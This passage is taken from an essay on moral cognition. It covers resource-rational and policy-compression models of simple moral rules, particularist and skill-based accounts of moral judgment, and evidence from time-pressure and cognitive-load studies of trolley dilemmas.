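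The solution is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen, and to correct for this in the average. Under the recommended formula, how often an outcome is imagined is proportional to its probability times its distance from the gamble's average value. Death then comes to mind half the time instead of one time in six, and each imagined death counts for only a third as much. After three imagined rounds the agent refuses 87.5% of the time, more often than after ten fair ones. Agrawal and Danks say that a single biased sample gives a 99.99% chance of refusing, but by their formula that takes 14 samples, which is still far fewer than the 51 needed with fair sampling.

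Someone who thinks this way will seem preoccupied with unlikely catastrophes. An onlooker might conclude that she cares about safety above everything else, when her values are ordinary and she is only saving effort by imagining few outcomes.

Agrawal and Danks use the same reasoning to explain why people condemn incest even in Haidt's story, where nobody is harmed. Incest normally resembles Russian roulette, since it combines a small gain with a risk of something terrible. A person who hears a version without the risk could reconsider, but she would gain so little that she is better off keeping her rule. This may well explain a quick answer on a questionnaire, but it is less convincing for the people Haidt interviewed, who kept their view even after discussing the case. Perhaps they didn't believe that the siblings would escape psychological harm, a possibility Agrawal and Danks acknowledge,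 or perhaps they valued something other than the consequences.

### Measuring the simplicity of a policy

So far the limit has been a cost in time. Other researchers measure it in information. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, start from the idea of a policy, which specifies how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. A policy that depends heavily on the situation is hard to store and to carry out. They measure this dependence with a quantity from information theory, the mutual information between situations (S) and actions (A), and call it policy complexity:

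I(S;A) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) ÷ P(a)]

The sum runs over every combination of situation and action. P(s) is how often the situation occurs, π(a|s) is how likely the person is to take the action in that situation, and P(a) is how often she takes it overall. The result is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the situation by seeing what she did. If she does the same thing in every situation, the observer learns nothing and the complexity is zero. In the theory of policy compression, a limited agent gets as much reward as it can while keeping I(S;A) within its capacity.

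Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend and faces one of four equally likely situations. In three of them, nothing has come up and it is best to keep the promise. In the fourth, her neighbour urgently needs a lift and it is best to break the promise. Under the ideal policy, she keeps her promise three-quarters of the time. Keeping it uses log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) = 0.415 bits and breaking it uses log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits, so the average is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits.

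If she has no bits available, she must act the same way in all four situations. The best choice then depends on how much is at stake in the exceptional one. In the table, a wrong choice is always worth 0.

| Policy | Bits needed | Average value if every right choice is worth 1 | Average value if the exception is worth 10 and the others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always break | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
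| Keep in three, break in one | 0.81 | 1 | 3.25 |

She should always keep her promises if the neighbour wants a lift to the shops, and always break them if he needs to get to hospital. She cares about her friend and her neighbour just as much in both cases, and only what the neighbour stands to lose has changed. But anyone who watched her repeatedly break promises would probably decide that they meant nothing to her. With 0.81 bits available, she would keep three promises out of four whether the neighbour was going to the shops or to hospital.

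Most real agents have some capacity but not enough. The best policy for them has this form:

π*(a|s) ∝ P*(a) × exp[β Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the value of the action in that situation, P*(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall, and β is larger for agents with more capacity. The P*(a) term favors actions the agent often takes in other situations. If every right choice is worth 1 and the woman has a capacity of 0.34 bits, her best policy is to keep her promise 97.5% of the time when she should keep it, and to break it 67.5% of the time when she should break it. She then averages 0.9, compared with the 0.75 she could get with no bits. Most of her errors are failures to make exceptions, where she keeps a promise she ought to break.

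Lai and Gershman also expect people to respond more slowly when an action uses more bits. In this example, breaking a promise uses nearly five times as many bits as keeping one, so it should take longer even when it is clearly right. In Greene's dual-process model, slow thinking favours consequentialist judgments, whereas on Lai and Gershman's account the delay depends on how unusual the response is for the person giving it. Someone who had spent her life weighing outcomes should therefore take longer to follow a rule than to choose the action that saves more lives.

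### Tests on people

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people online, who had to learn which of three keys earned a reward for each picture they saw, such as a fruit or an animal. In the task that most resembles the promise example, two of the three pictures had the same best key and the third had its own. When the researchers cut the time limit from two seconds to one, people's policies became simpler by about half a standard deviation. People also pressed the common key more often for the exceptional picture, an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but their errors on the other two pictures did not change significantly. Carelessness under time pressure does not easily explain this pattern on its own, because it should have increased errors on all three pictures.

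In another of their tasks, two of the pictures each had two equally good keys, and one of those keys was also right for the remaining picture. People preferred the shared key, although its only advantage was a simpler policy.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, added something like a cautious rule of thumb. Each of six pictures had its own best key, and a seventh "safety" key gave a small reward whatever the picture. As the deadline shortened from two seconds to one second to half a second, people relied more on the safety key and used fewer different keys. Most came fairly close to the best result possible for the complexity of their policy. But thirteen participants earned less than they would have by pressing the safety key every time, so resource rationality evidently doesn't describe everyone perfectly.

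People seem to avoid complexity because it takes effort, and not only because their capacity for it is limited. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment that works reasonably well for most patients because tailoring it to each one would be exhausting. They analysed four experiments with 468 participants. People used simpler policies than would have earned them the most money, even after the researchers allowed for the time that complex policies take. They used more complex policies when the rewards were larger. The results fitted best if each additional bit of complexity takes more effort than the one before.

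One result in the last experiment did not fit. In the low-reward condition, people who did perfectly earned less than a cent more than people who did terribly. If thinking takes any effort, they should hardly have bothered, but they went on matching their responses to the pictures. To explain this, Liu and colleagues assumed that people get some satisfaction from being right, and set its value at 75% of the reward in the high-paying condition. They call this assumption ad hoc. It is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in using such models to learn about values. Someone who uses a simple policy may find thinking an effort or may not care much about the reward, and if she uses a complex one, a researcher can always suppose that she values something he hadn't counted.

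These tasks are fairly good evidence that people who are short of time simplify their behaviour in the way the theory predicts, at least over a few hundred key presses. None of the tasks involved morality, so we can still only guess whether the same thing happens with promises.

Besides saving effort, simple policies may make an agent less vulnerable to change. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) simulated agents that learn by trial and error to cross a grid without falling into a hole or off a cliff. They penalised the agents for complexity and changed the hazards every hundred attempts, using twenty maps in all. Agents with a higher penalty lost less reward when the map changed, because they had tailored their behaviour less closely to the old one, but they also gained less reward once they had settled in. By analogy,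 someone who moves often between workplaces or countries might do well with a few broad moral rules, while someone who stays put might do better to learn the local exceptions.

### Agreement as the ideal

Agrawal and Danks assume that the ideal behind our rules is the best total outcome. Four cognitive scientists have proposed a different one. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, argue that much of human morality approximates what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain with each other. Their view belongs to the contractualist tradition in philosophy, which bases morality on agreement. (Levine and other colleagues have since applied it to AI.)

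The division with the highest total value can be quite different from the one people would agree to. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is highest, at $20, if the second person gets all ten, but then the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers will choose the division that gives the largest product of their gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second gets $10, for a total of $15. Levine and colleagues think most people would find this division fairer.

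Real bargaining takes time, and the other person may not be available, so people approximate it. They can simplify the process of reaching an agreement, the terms it covers, or both. If you are hungry and your colleague keeps granola bars in her desk, you could ask her for one. If she is away, you could imagine what she would say or, with less effort still, go by what she said last time. You could also make the terms more general, to avoid working out a new agreement for every granola bar. The two of you might have a rough understanding of how much weight each should give the other's interests, and you could then do whatever is best overall according to those weights. Or you could have a rule, such as "don't take food from other people's desks".

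A rule has to be general enough to be worth having. Levine and colleagues give the example of a rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress in a particular café on 7 May, which would never cause a mistake but which nobody would need more than once. At the other extreme, the rule "Don't do anything!" applies to every situation but is usually wrong. The best rules are between these extremes and save enough effort to outweigh the mistakes they cause.

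On this theory, the deontological and consequentialist judgments that Greene attributes to competing processes are both ways of approximating an agreement. Levine and colleagues cite an experiment about a person who stands to earn a large sum by painting an absent neighbour's house blue. People's judgments depended on whether he would give the neighbour a big enough share of the money for her to have agreed. This predicted their judgments better than either a rule about property or a sum of welfare did.

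Levine and colleagues don't claim that their theory explains everything. It doesn't cover the condemnation of acts without victims, such as the incest in Haidt's story, or the duty that parents feel toward their children. It also has trouble with exploitation. Suppose the person who gets $2 from each token has an offer of $8 elsewhere. Her gain from a deal is now 2(10 − x) − 8, and the product of the two people's gains is largest when the other person gets three tokens instead of five. Likewise, a worker with no alternatives may accept miserable wages because they are better than nothing. Both sides agree and benefit, but many people still think the deal is wrong. Levine and colleagues accept that ideas about equal rights may come from somewhere else.

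A consequentialist, a contractualist and someone who thinks that promises matter in themselves could all have good reason to adopt the rule "keep your promises". Agrawal and Danks say that their method presupposes a standard of rightness instead of supplying one, and that it works with other standards too. So even if we knew that a person's rules were perfectly efficient for someone with her limits, we still wouldn't know which standard of rightness they served.

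### What if people learn their values under the same limits?

All these models fix the agent's values in advance, as does the model of the moderator and the polarised group. Agrawal and Danks give the woman a utility for each outcome, Lai and Gershman choose which keys earn a reward, and Levine and colleagues start from what each bargainer wants. They therefore show only that a limited agent should often have a simpler policy than an unlimited one.

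But people have to learn at least some of their values, with the same limited minds that they use to make decisions. Wu and Sims's simulation gives an idea of what could happen. Their agents don't learn how good an action is and then take account of the effort. The program subtracts the charge for complexity from the reward first, and the agent learns from what is left:

net reward = reward − β × log [π(a|s) ÷ p(a)]

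Here p(a) is how often the agent has been taking the action. Suppose the woman in the promise example learned this way and followed the ideal policy, with a penalty of 0.4 per bit. She would estimate that keeping a promise when she should is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.415, or 0.83, and that breaking one when she should is worth only 1 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.2, although both are really worth 1. If the penalty then disappeared, she would go on underrating the exception until she had relearned its worth from experience. But these numbers are forecasts of how well an action will turn out, allowing for effort. She doesn't treat them as mattering in themselves, and the reward behind them hasn't changed.

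A limited learner may also stop looking for evidence. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023), an agent chooses between three options and is unsure how good each one is. When information is easy to process, the agent chooses each option with a probability roughly equal to the chance it gives that option of being the best. When information is moderately hard to process, it sticks to the option that looks best so far, so it could stay wrong about the other two. Similarly, a child who always shares her toys because sharing once went well may never find out whether she would mind not sharing.

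*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) presents the most direct model of how a limited agent learns what matters. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the world and which results are good. Learning both exactly might take more information than it can acquire, so it aims to learn a simplified version of the task that requires the fewest bits while keeping the loss of accuracy below a certain level. The agent can also simplify the reward function, which specifies what is good.

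They also give an upper limit on how much the agent loses by learning this way. One part of the limit depends on how many bits the agent has to learn and grows with the square root of the number of attempts. The other depends on how much accuracy the agent gives up and grows in proportion to the number of attempts. With few attempts it can make sense to aim for something crude, but over a long life the inaccuracy adds up to a larger loss. If Griffiths is right that a short life is one of the basic human limits, people have more reason than a longer-lived learner would to settle for a simple account of what is good.

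Even here, the researchers measure the loss against the true task, so there is still a fixed standard of what is good outside the agent's mind, though the agent may never have it. If a child learned morality like this, she might pick up "keeping promises is good" and never learn the exception for when a neighbour needs to get to hospital. More thought might not help her, as with Baron's overgeneralised rules.

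## The view that good moral judgment is a skill that resists rules

Some philosophers think people get better at moral judgment much as they get better at driving, by practising until they no longer need the rules they started with. On this view, a child who has learned that keeping promises is good, but none of the exceptions, may be a beginner. If so, the crude rules that suit a limited agent in the resource-rational models are mainly for beginners and people in unfamiliar situations. An experienced person could quickly respond to far more of a situation than any rule covers.

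The idea goes back to Aristotle. He thought generalisations about ethics hold only "for the most part", and that in particular cases "judgment depends on perception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) recounts. He wrote that anyone can give money away, but it is hard to give the right amount to the right person at the right time. Someone who reliably gets such things right has practical wisdom, which comes from a good upbringing and long experience. Scholars still argue about how far Aristotle meant to do without principles, since he also said that some acts, such as murder, are always wrong.

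John McDowell, who revived the idea in 1979, described the good person as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". When a friend says she is fine, such a person may see that she wants company. Generalists, philosophers who think morality depends on principles, reply that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. So someone who simply sees what to do may still be following a rule they couldn't state.

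### From rules to responses

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, tried to explain how people acquire this kind of perception. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages in learning a skill, with driving and chess as examples.

| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed | Gives each piece a points value and trades whenever she would gain points |
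| Advanced beginner | Also listens for an engine that is racing or straining | Learns to spot a weakened king's side and attack it |
| Competent | Works out that she is taking a bend too fast, then decides whether to brake | Chooses a plan and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it |
| Proficient | Senses that she is going too fast, then decides what to do | Sees that she should attack, then calculates how |
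| Expert | Lifts her foot without thinking about it | Usually sees the best move at once |

Mental limits cause the most trouble at the competent stage. By then the learner has noticed so many features that she can't attend to them all, so she picks a plan and looks only at the few that matter for it. A resource-rational agent would do much the same. But nobody can tell her which plan to pick. She makes up rules for choosing, finds that each works on some occasions and fails on others, and feels relief or dismay at the results. After enough of these experiences, Dreyfus and Dreyfus think, she starts to recognise kinds of situation and the response that suits each. Recognition takes very little attention, so she no longer has to ignore most features of the situation.

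Dreyfus and Dreyfus tested this on an international chess master, Julio Kaplan. He played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers, which he heard as beeps at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker master, and his play remained fluid and strategic. But Kaplan was only one player, Dreyfus and Dreyfus report no scores, and we can't tell how much better he would have played without the beeps.

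Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that if their model is right, and if moral behaviour is a skill like these, it should develop in the same way. Their example, which they admit is greatly oversimplified, is a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where her friend is, she tells him, and the friend dies. Out of guilt and regret, she adopts a maxim that allows lies to prevent serious harm, but eventually that maxim fails too. In the end she tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any maxim. Agrawal and Danks would have her keep the crude rule and think harder when a life is at stake, whereas Dreyfus and Dreyfus expect experts to hardly think at all in familiar situations.

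The comparison with driving is weakest on feedback. A driver who misjudges a bend skids, but someone who tells a needlessly hurtful truth may never find out. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that ethics has no independent test of success. They define an ethical expert as someone who does what people already accepted as experts do and approve, a definition they call circular "but not viciously so". By this definition, a young man who grew up among slave owners could pass through all five stages and make fluent, finely graded and appalling judgments about slaves. Dreyfus and Dreyfus don't rule out criticism of a community's practices, but they think it needs a separate justification. Their model therefore describes how much of a situation a practised judge responds to, whether or not she is right. It still bears on the simplicity of values, since the slave owner's judgments aren't simple either.

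If experts act without principles, asking people for their principles is a poor way to find out what they value. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg did something close to this when he told people about Heinz, whose wife needs a drug he can't afford, and asked whether Heinz should steal it. He gave the highest rank to those who reasoned from universal principles, such as the priority of life over property. In 1982 Carol Gilligan defended a girl called Amy, who did badly on Kohlberg's scale because she looked for a way to meet the wife's need without breaking off relations with the druggist.

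Dreyfus and Dreyfus side with Gilligan but think she weakened her own discovery by looking for the principle behind Amy's answer. When Gilligan asked her more intuitive subjects for their principles, they gave banal answers, such as that they tried to make the world a better place. An interviewer who took that answer literally would conclude that the speaker had one very simple value, even if her judgments in actual cases depended on dozens of things.

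Bartsch and Wright made a related point in their 2005 reply to Sunstein, arguing that intuitions need not lead to error and that moral principles share the faults he found in heuristics. They suggested that people may rely more on intuitive responsiveness to situations as they develop morally. Wright, in *Is Ethics a Skill?*, discusses the Dreyfus model as an account of this kind, in which people move away from principles as they mature morally. If people do develop this way, an adult's instant answer may take more into account than a child's careful one, so a fast judgment need not be crude. But this remains a proposal until someone compares the judgments of people at different stages of moral development.

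### Reasons that change sides

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that experts don't use moral rules. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that morality doesn't depend on such rules existing. He bases this on what he calls holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all.

Suppose a man at a dinner party thinks of a funny remark. Ordinarily its being funny is a reason to make it, but not if nobody there would get the joke. If the conversation has become needlessly gloomy, the humour counts for more than usual. If the joke is at the expense of a shy guest, the humour may count against it, because a joke that got a laugh would humiliate her more than one that fell flat. Particularists call an audience that would get the joke an enabler and the gloom an intensifier. They affect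 whether the remark's being funny counts, and how much, rather than adding further reasons to make it.

Someone could object that humour always counts a little in a remark's favour but is outweighed by the guest's feelings. Dancy's answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is the example of a torturer sweating from his work. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but Dancy thinks the torturer's discomfort gives us no reason at all to wipe his. A utilitarian who thinks all discomfort is bad will disagree, and will see a small reason to do it.

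A better reply for generalists is that holism is compatible with rules. "Humour counts in favour of a remark if people will get it and it won't hurt anyone" is a rule, and it allows the same feature to count in one case and not in another. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant arguably treated happiness this way, as counting in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy answers that such rules keep growing, with no obvious place to stop. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act was immoral, or someone extracted the promise by threats, and so on. He allows that somebody might eventually complete the list, but he thinks a promise can count in an ordinary case without a complete list. That seems fair as a description of how people judge, but if the list can be completed, there is a rule even if nobody uses it.

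If Dancy is right about reasons, it is harder to say how many things a person values. A host who enjoys humour only when it is kind may have one value with a condition, or two values that interact, and his behaviour at dinner would look the same either way.

### Could a finite mind learn it?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people could never learn a morality without patterns. They begin with the way our judgments change as we learn more. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first opinion. Based on the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, their argument runs roughly as follows:

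1. Two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, such as in what people intended or who was hurt.
2. So the other facts settle which acts are right, and in principle there is a complete list of possible situations with the right verdict for each.
3. Nobody could learn this list item by item, because it may be infinite and people meet only finitely many cases.
4. But people do apply the word "right" competently to cases they have never met before.
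5. They could do this only if right acts had something in common that a finite person could pick up.
6. A statement connecting that common element with rightness is a moral principle, so there are moral principles.

The third step holds even for short lists of features. Suppose only 20 features ever mattered and each was either present or absent. They could combine in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576. Someone who met ten new combinations every day for 70 years would meet 255,500 of them, about a quarter, and would have to extend what she had learned to the rest.

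Particularists attack the fifth step. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts for the sake of argument that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can allow. One of his models is psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. People learn the word "bird" from typical birds, which have wings and feathers and can fly. They then apply it to penguins, which have enough of the typical properties even though they can't fly. All birds do share an ancestor, but children don't learn the word by checking ancestry. Likewise, someone could learn "right" from typical right acts and extend it to others that resemble them closely enough. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, agrees that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling reason to think that right acts must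 have something in common. However, the comparison with birds doesn't prove that "right" works the same way.

The prototype theory also replaces one kind of pattern with another. A finite person can learn to judge whether an act has enough of the typical properties, and we could write that test down as a scoring system. Dancy has shown that right acts need not all share a feature, but he still needs some regularity that a learner can pick up.

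Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small one on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible, then tested it on another 267. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, and the description included a motive and a consequence. The training labels didn't indicate which cases were alike, but the network arranged them by similarity as it learned to sort them. For example, it classed killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, although by one measure that case was more similar to the permissible ones. People may do something similar when an analogy changes their minds about a case.

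The network shows that a small, finite system can learn from cases without anyone giving it a moral rule. If it has the usual layout for its type, its knowledge consists of about 800 connection strengths, and we couldn't learn anything about killing by reading through them. Guarini still thinks the network's behaviour is best described with standards such as "killing counts against an act", which always count in the same direction but vary in strength from case to case, so he doesn't conclude that Dancy is right. The network also learned much faster when it had to give a verdict on each part of a description as it arrived, instead of waiting for the end. This is a little like telling a child that killing is wrong before explaining self-defence. The cases involved only two people and two kinds of act, which is a very small sample of morality.

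We can use the 20 features again to see how complicated a learnable morality could be. In the simplest case, each feature always has the same weight, and an act is right if the weights of the features present add up to more than zero. A learner then needs 20 numbers. Suppose instead that Dancy is right that features affect each other, but that they do so only in pairs, as when the guest's shyness changes the value of the joke. There are 190 possible pairs, so the learner needs 210 numbers in total. A person meets thousands of cases while growing up, so she could plausibly learn something like this, though she could never recite it. But if every combination had its own verdict, unrelated to the others, she could learn nothing about a new combination even from a lifetime of cases.

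So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a finite mind needs some pattern. Their objection would defeat a particularist who thought that past cases had no bearing on new ones, but Dancy says that they show us what might matter in a new case, without guaranteeing that it will. The objection also doesn't establish that the pattern must be short. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also by Guarini, uses the term "surveyable" for a standard of limited length and complexity, and a table of 210 interacting weights is hardly surveyable. Human limits do restrict how complicated a person's moral outlook can be, but it could still be far more complicated than any rule she can put into words.

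McKeever and Ridge argue that wise people need more than this. They imagine Wanda, a columnist who visits an alien planet. They think a wise person with enough time and all the non-moral facts could work out what is right there, but only if she had at least an implicit grasp of a finite set of principles. Critics reply that this view expects too much of wisdom. Uri Leibowitz, who offers a particularist account of moral knowledge in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), thinks of wisdom as a skill that works in a wide range of situations but can fail in a completely new one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say much the same about "life-boat" cases, where survivors must decide whom to sacrifice. An expert has no relevant experience of such cases, so she falls back on principles, and her decisions are crude.

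Nate Jackson, in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, finds that Dancy has little to say about how anyone could teach morality without relying on rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus can at least answer that children start with rules and learn the rest from experience. On that account, the rules that parents pass on would be much simpler than the parents' own judgment.

### What to expect if judgment is a skill

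If moral judgment is a skill, experience should increase the number of cues that affect a person's judgments, and the effect of each cue should depend more on the others. Researchers could test this by giving beginners and experienced people the same realistic cases and changing the cues separately, then together. Studies of working experts and of philosophers already provide some evidence. But a defender of resource rationality could explain the same result by saying that a complicated policy takes less effort with practice.

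The two views differ more clearly about the effects of pressure. Lai and Gershman's theory implies that people who are short of time fall back on whatever they do most often. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would expect an experienced person in a familiar situation to perform almost as well under pressure, as Kaplan did. They would expect time pressure and mental load to impair people at the competent stage more, because they still have to choose a plan and work through it. In unfamiliar cases even experts must reason from principles, so load should affect them too.

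This makes the skill view hard to test with sacrificial dilemmas. Hardly anyone has experience of runaway trolleys, so Dreyfus and Dreyfus could say they would expect crude answers under cognitive load from people with nothing to draw on. A fairer test would use everyday cases involving promises, favours, small lies and queues. Researchers would also need to decide in advance who counts as experienced, perhaps by years of practice or reputation among colleagues. Otherwise a defender of the view could say that anyone who gave a crude answer wasn't an expert.

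If this view is right, the principles people give should also be a poor guide to how they judge, and asking them to settle on a principle first should make their judgments cruder. Defenders of the view disagree about how much an expert could explain afterwards. McDowell thinks an expert could put her understanding into concepts, while Hubert Dreyfus, in van Grunsven's account of their dispute, thinks she couldn't. So if experienced people gave detailed and accurate reasons for their quick decisions, that would count against Dreyfus but not McDowell.

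The nurse at the walk-in clinic would also behave differently on this view. If she follows the queue only as a shortcut, her concern for need should return on a quiet afternoon, but if she is an expert, it should show even on the busiest day. An expert would call most patients in order, but she would need only a glance at the man turning grey in his chair to take him first.

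## Time pressure and mental load in dilemmas about killing one to save several

Greene's dual-process model predicts that people who are short of time or attention will give fewer consequentialist answers to dilemmas such as Switch and Footbridge, and that people who think harder will give more. Psychologists have tested these predictions on more than 14,000 people and found at most a very small effect.

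### The first experiments

In 2008 Greene and four colleagues gave 82 people dilemmas like Footbridge, in which someone would have to harm the victim directly. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen's (2025) critique of the dual-process model, the text appeared one character at a time while digits scrolled past underneath. Under load, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Greene's team expected the load to make consequentialist answers slower, rarer or both. Consequentialist answers took about 0.75 seconds longer but were just as common, and the speed of deontological answers didn't change.

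The delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Jonathan Baron and his colleagues found that consequentialist answers are slower than deontological ones in dilemmas like Footbridge, where few people give them, but not in dilemmas that split people evenly. So people may be slow because their answer is unusual for that dilemma, which fits Lai and Gershman's idea that unusual responses use more bits. If unusual answers take more effort, mental load should slow them more, whether they are consequentialist or deontological. Baron and Burcu Gürçay later combined 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which judgment a person would make.

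In 2011, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig reported a change in the judgments themselves. In their first experiment, 67 people answered either under time pressure or after a delay. In their second, they told 80 people either to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate. In both, as Greene would predict, the quicker group gave more deontological answers to dilemmas like Footbridge, but not to impersonal ones like Switch. However, with about 33 people in each group, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it was likely either to miss a small effect or to exaggerate it.

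### A much larger sample

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged Switch, Footbridge and two other dilemmas. In Fumes, a hospital watchman can divert deadly gas from a room with three patients to a room with one. In Lifeboat, an overloaded boat will sink unless someone throws an injured passenger overboard. In the time-pressure experiment, 1,102 people either had at most 35 seconds to answer or had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The other 311 took part in a cognitive load experiment. The table gives the percentage who thought the harmful act was right.

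| Dilemma | Time limit | Forced delay | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66 | 59 | 67 | 72 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Fumes | 59 | 55 | 69 | 80 |
| Lifeboat, first version | 46 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Lifeboat, second version | – | – | 23 | 18 |
| All dilemmas | 49 | 45 | 46 | 51 |

Neither time pressure nor mental load had a significant effect overall. The clearest difference was in Footbridge, where people with a time limit were more willing to push the man, although Greene's model predicts they would be less willing. Mental load significantly changed only the answers to Fumes, in the direction Greene expects.

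These treatments may not have limited thinking much. Thirty-five seconds is short for reading and answering a hundred-word dilemma, but it leaves some time to think. The researchers checked their method on a separate jellybean task with a seven-second limit, so the check doesn't show what effect 35 seconds had on the dilemmas. In the load experiment, some participants only watched a seven-minute video beforehand while trying to ignore words on the screen, and they rated it barely more tiring than the control group did. The rest had to remember seven-digit numbers while they answered, and they rated this much more tiring than the control group rated remembering easy numbers.

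Quinlan and Cohen argue that the samples were too large for low statistical power to explain these results, but the time-pressure and load experiments could both easily have missed the real effect if it is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The time-pressure experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, and the load experiment had the same chance of detecting one of 0.32.

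### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses pool these experiments, and their results at first appear to disagree. The smaller one, from 2024, covers 44 articles with 14,003 participants. It includes studies of cognitive load, fatigue, time limits, and instructions or other prompts to think or to follow intuition. On average, these treatments changed judgments by 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). The effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

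The larger one, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025) by Fahrenwaldt, Olsen, Rahal and Fiedler, covers 731 effects from 139 studies. It found a significant but small effect in the same direction, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If half of the people who deliberate give the deontological answer, this means that about 54% of those who rely on intuition would.

On a common scale, the two results are very close. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the larger meta-analysis's odds ratio by 0.55 converts it to 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.13, which lies mostly inside the interval for the smaller one. Fahrenwaldt and her colleagues had about twice as many studies, so they could estimate the effect more precisely and rule out zero. The selection of studies may also matter, because the smaller meta-analysis includes only experiments that asked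 people what is right or acceptable, not what they would do.

Publication bias is a greater concern than the gap between 0.06 and 0.09. In the smaller meta-analysis, hardly any of the small published studies contradicted Greene, which suggests that such results often stayed unpublished. Adding 17 hypothetical missing studies to balance the pattern moved the estimate from slightly above zero to −0.02. Another correction, which uses the trend across studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, gave −0.11. That would be a significant effect in the opposite direction, but this method tends to overcorrect. Fahrenwaldt and her colleagues also searched for unpublished work, which reduces the problem, but such a search can miss results.

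In the experiments with a successful manipulation check, the average effect was 0.11 and statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the average in the other experiments. Defenders of Greene's model might still emphasize this subset, since it is the fairest test if the treatments often failed elsewhere. However, the most common check was whether people answered at different speeds, which a timer more or less guarantees.

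Other subsets are harder to reconcile with the model. The effect should be clearest in experiments that used only personal dilemmas like Footbridge, but it averaged 0.03 in those. It averaged −0.09 in experiments that combined several treatments, such as a deadline with an instruction to be intuitive, even though these should have restricted thinking most. The effect was 0.15 among students and also among Europeans, which no one had predicted. With so many ways to divide the data, a few subsets will look significant by chance.

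### Measuring rules and outcomes separately

A standard dilemma offers only two answers, so if fewer people accept the killing under mental load, we can't tell whether they are giving less weight to the number of lives or more weight to the rule against killing. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a method called process dissociation to separate these possibilities. They added congruent dilemmas, in which the harmful act would do more harm than it prevented, such as killing five people to save one. Both a rule against killing and a concern for outcomes are reasons to refuse in a congruent dilemma, while only the rule is a reason to refuse in a standard, or incongruent, one.

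The model assumes that concern for outcomes settles the answer with probability U. If it doesn't, the rule against harm settles the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. So:

share of congruent dilemmas in which she rejects harm = U + (1 − U) × D

share of incongruent dilemmas in which she rejects harm = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. Suppose a woman rejects harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Then U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71.

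The table shows three things that load might do to her.

| | U | D | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without load | 0.30 | 0.71 | 80% | 50% |
| Outcomes count for less | 0.20 | 0.71 | 77% | 57% |
| The rule counts for more | 0.30 | 0.82 | 87% | 57% |
| Both count for less | 0.20 | 0.63 | 70% | 50% |

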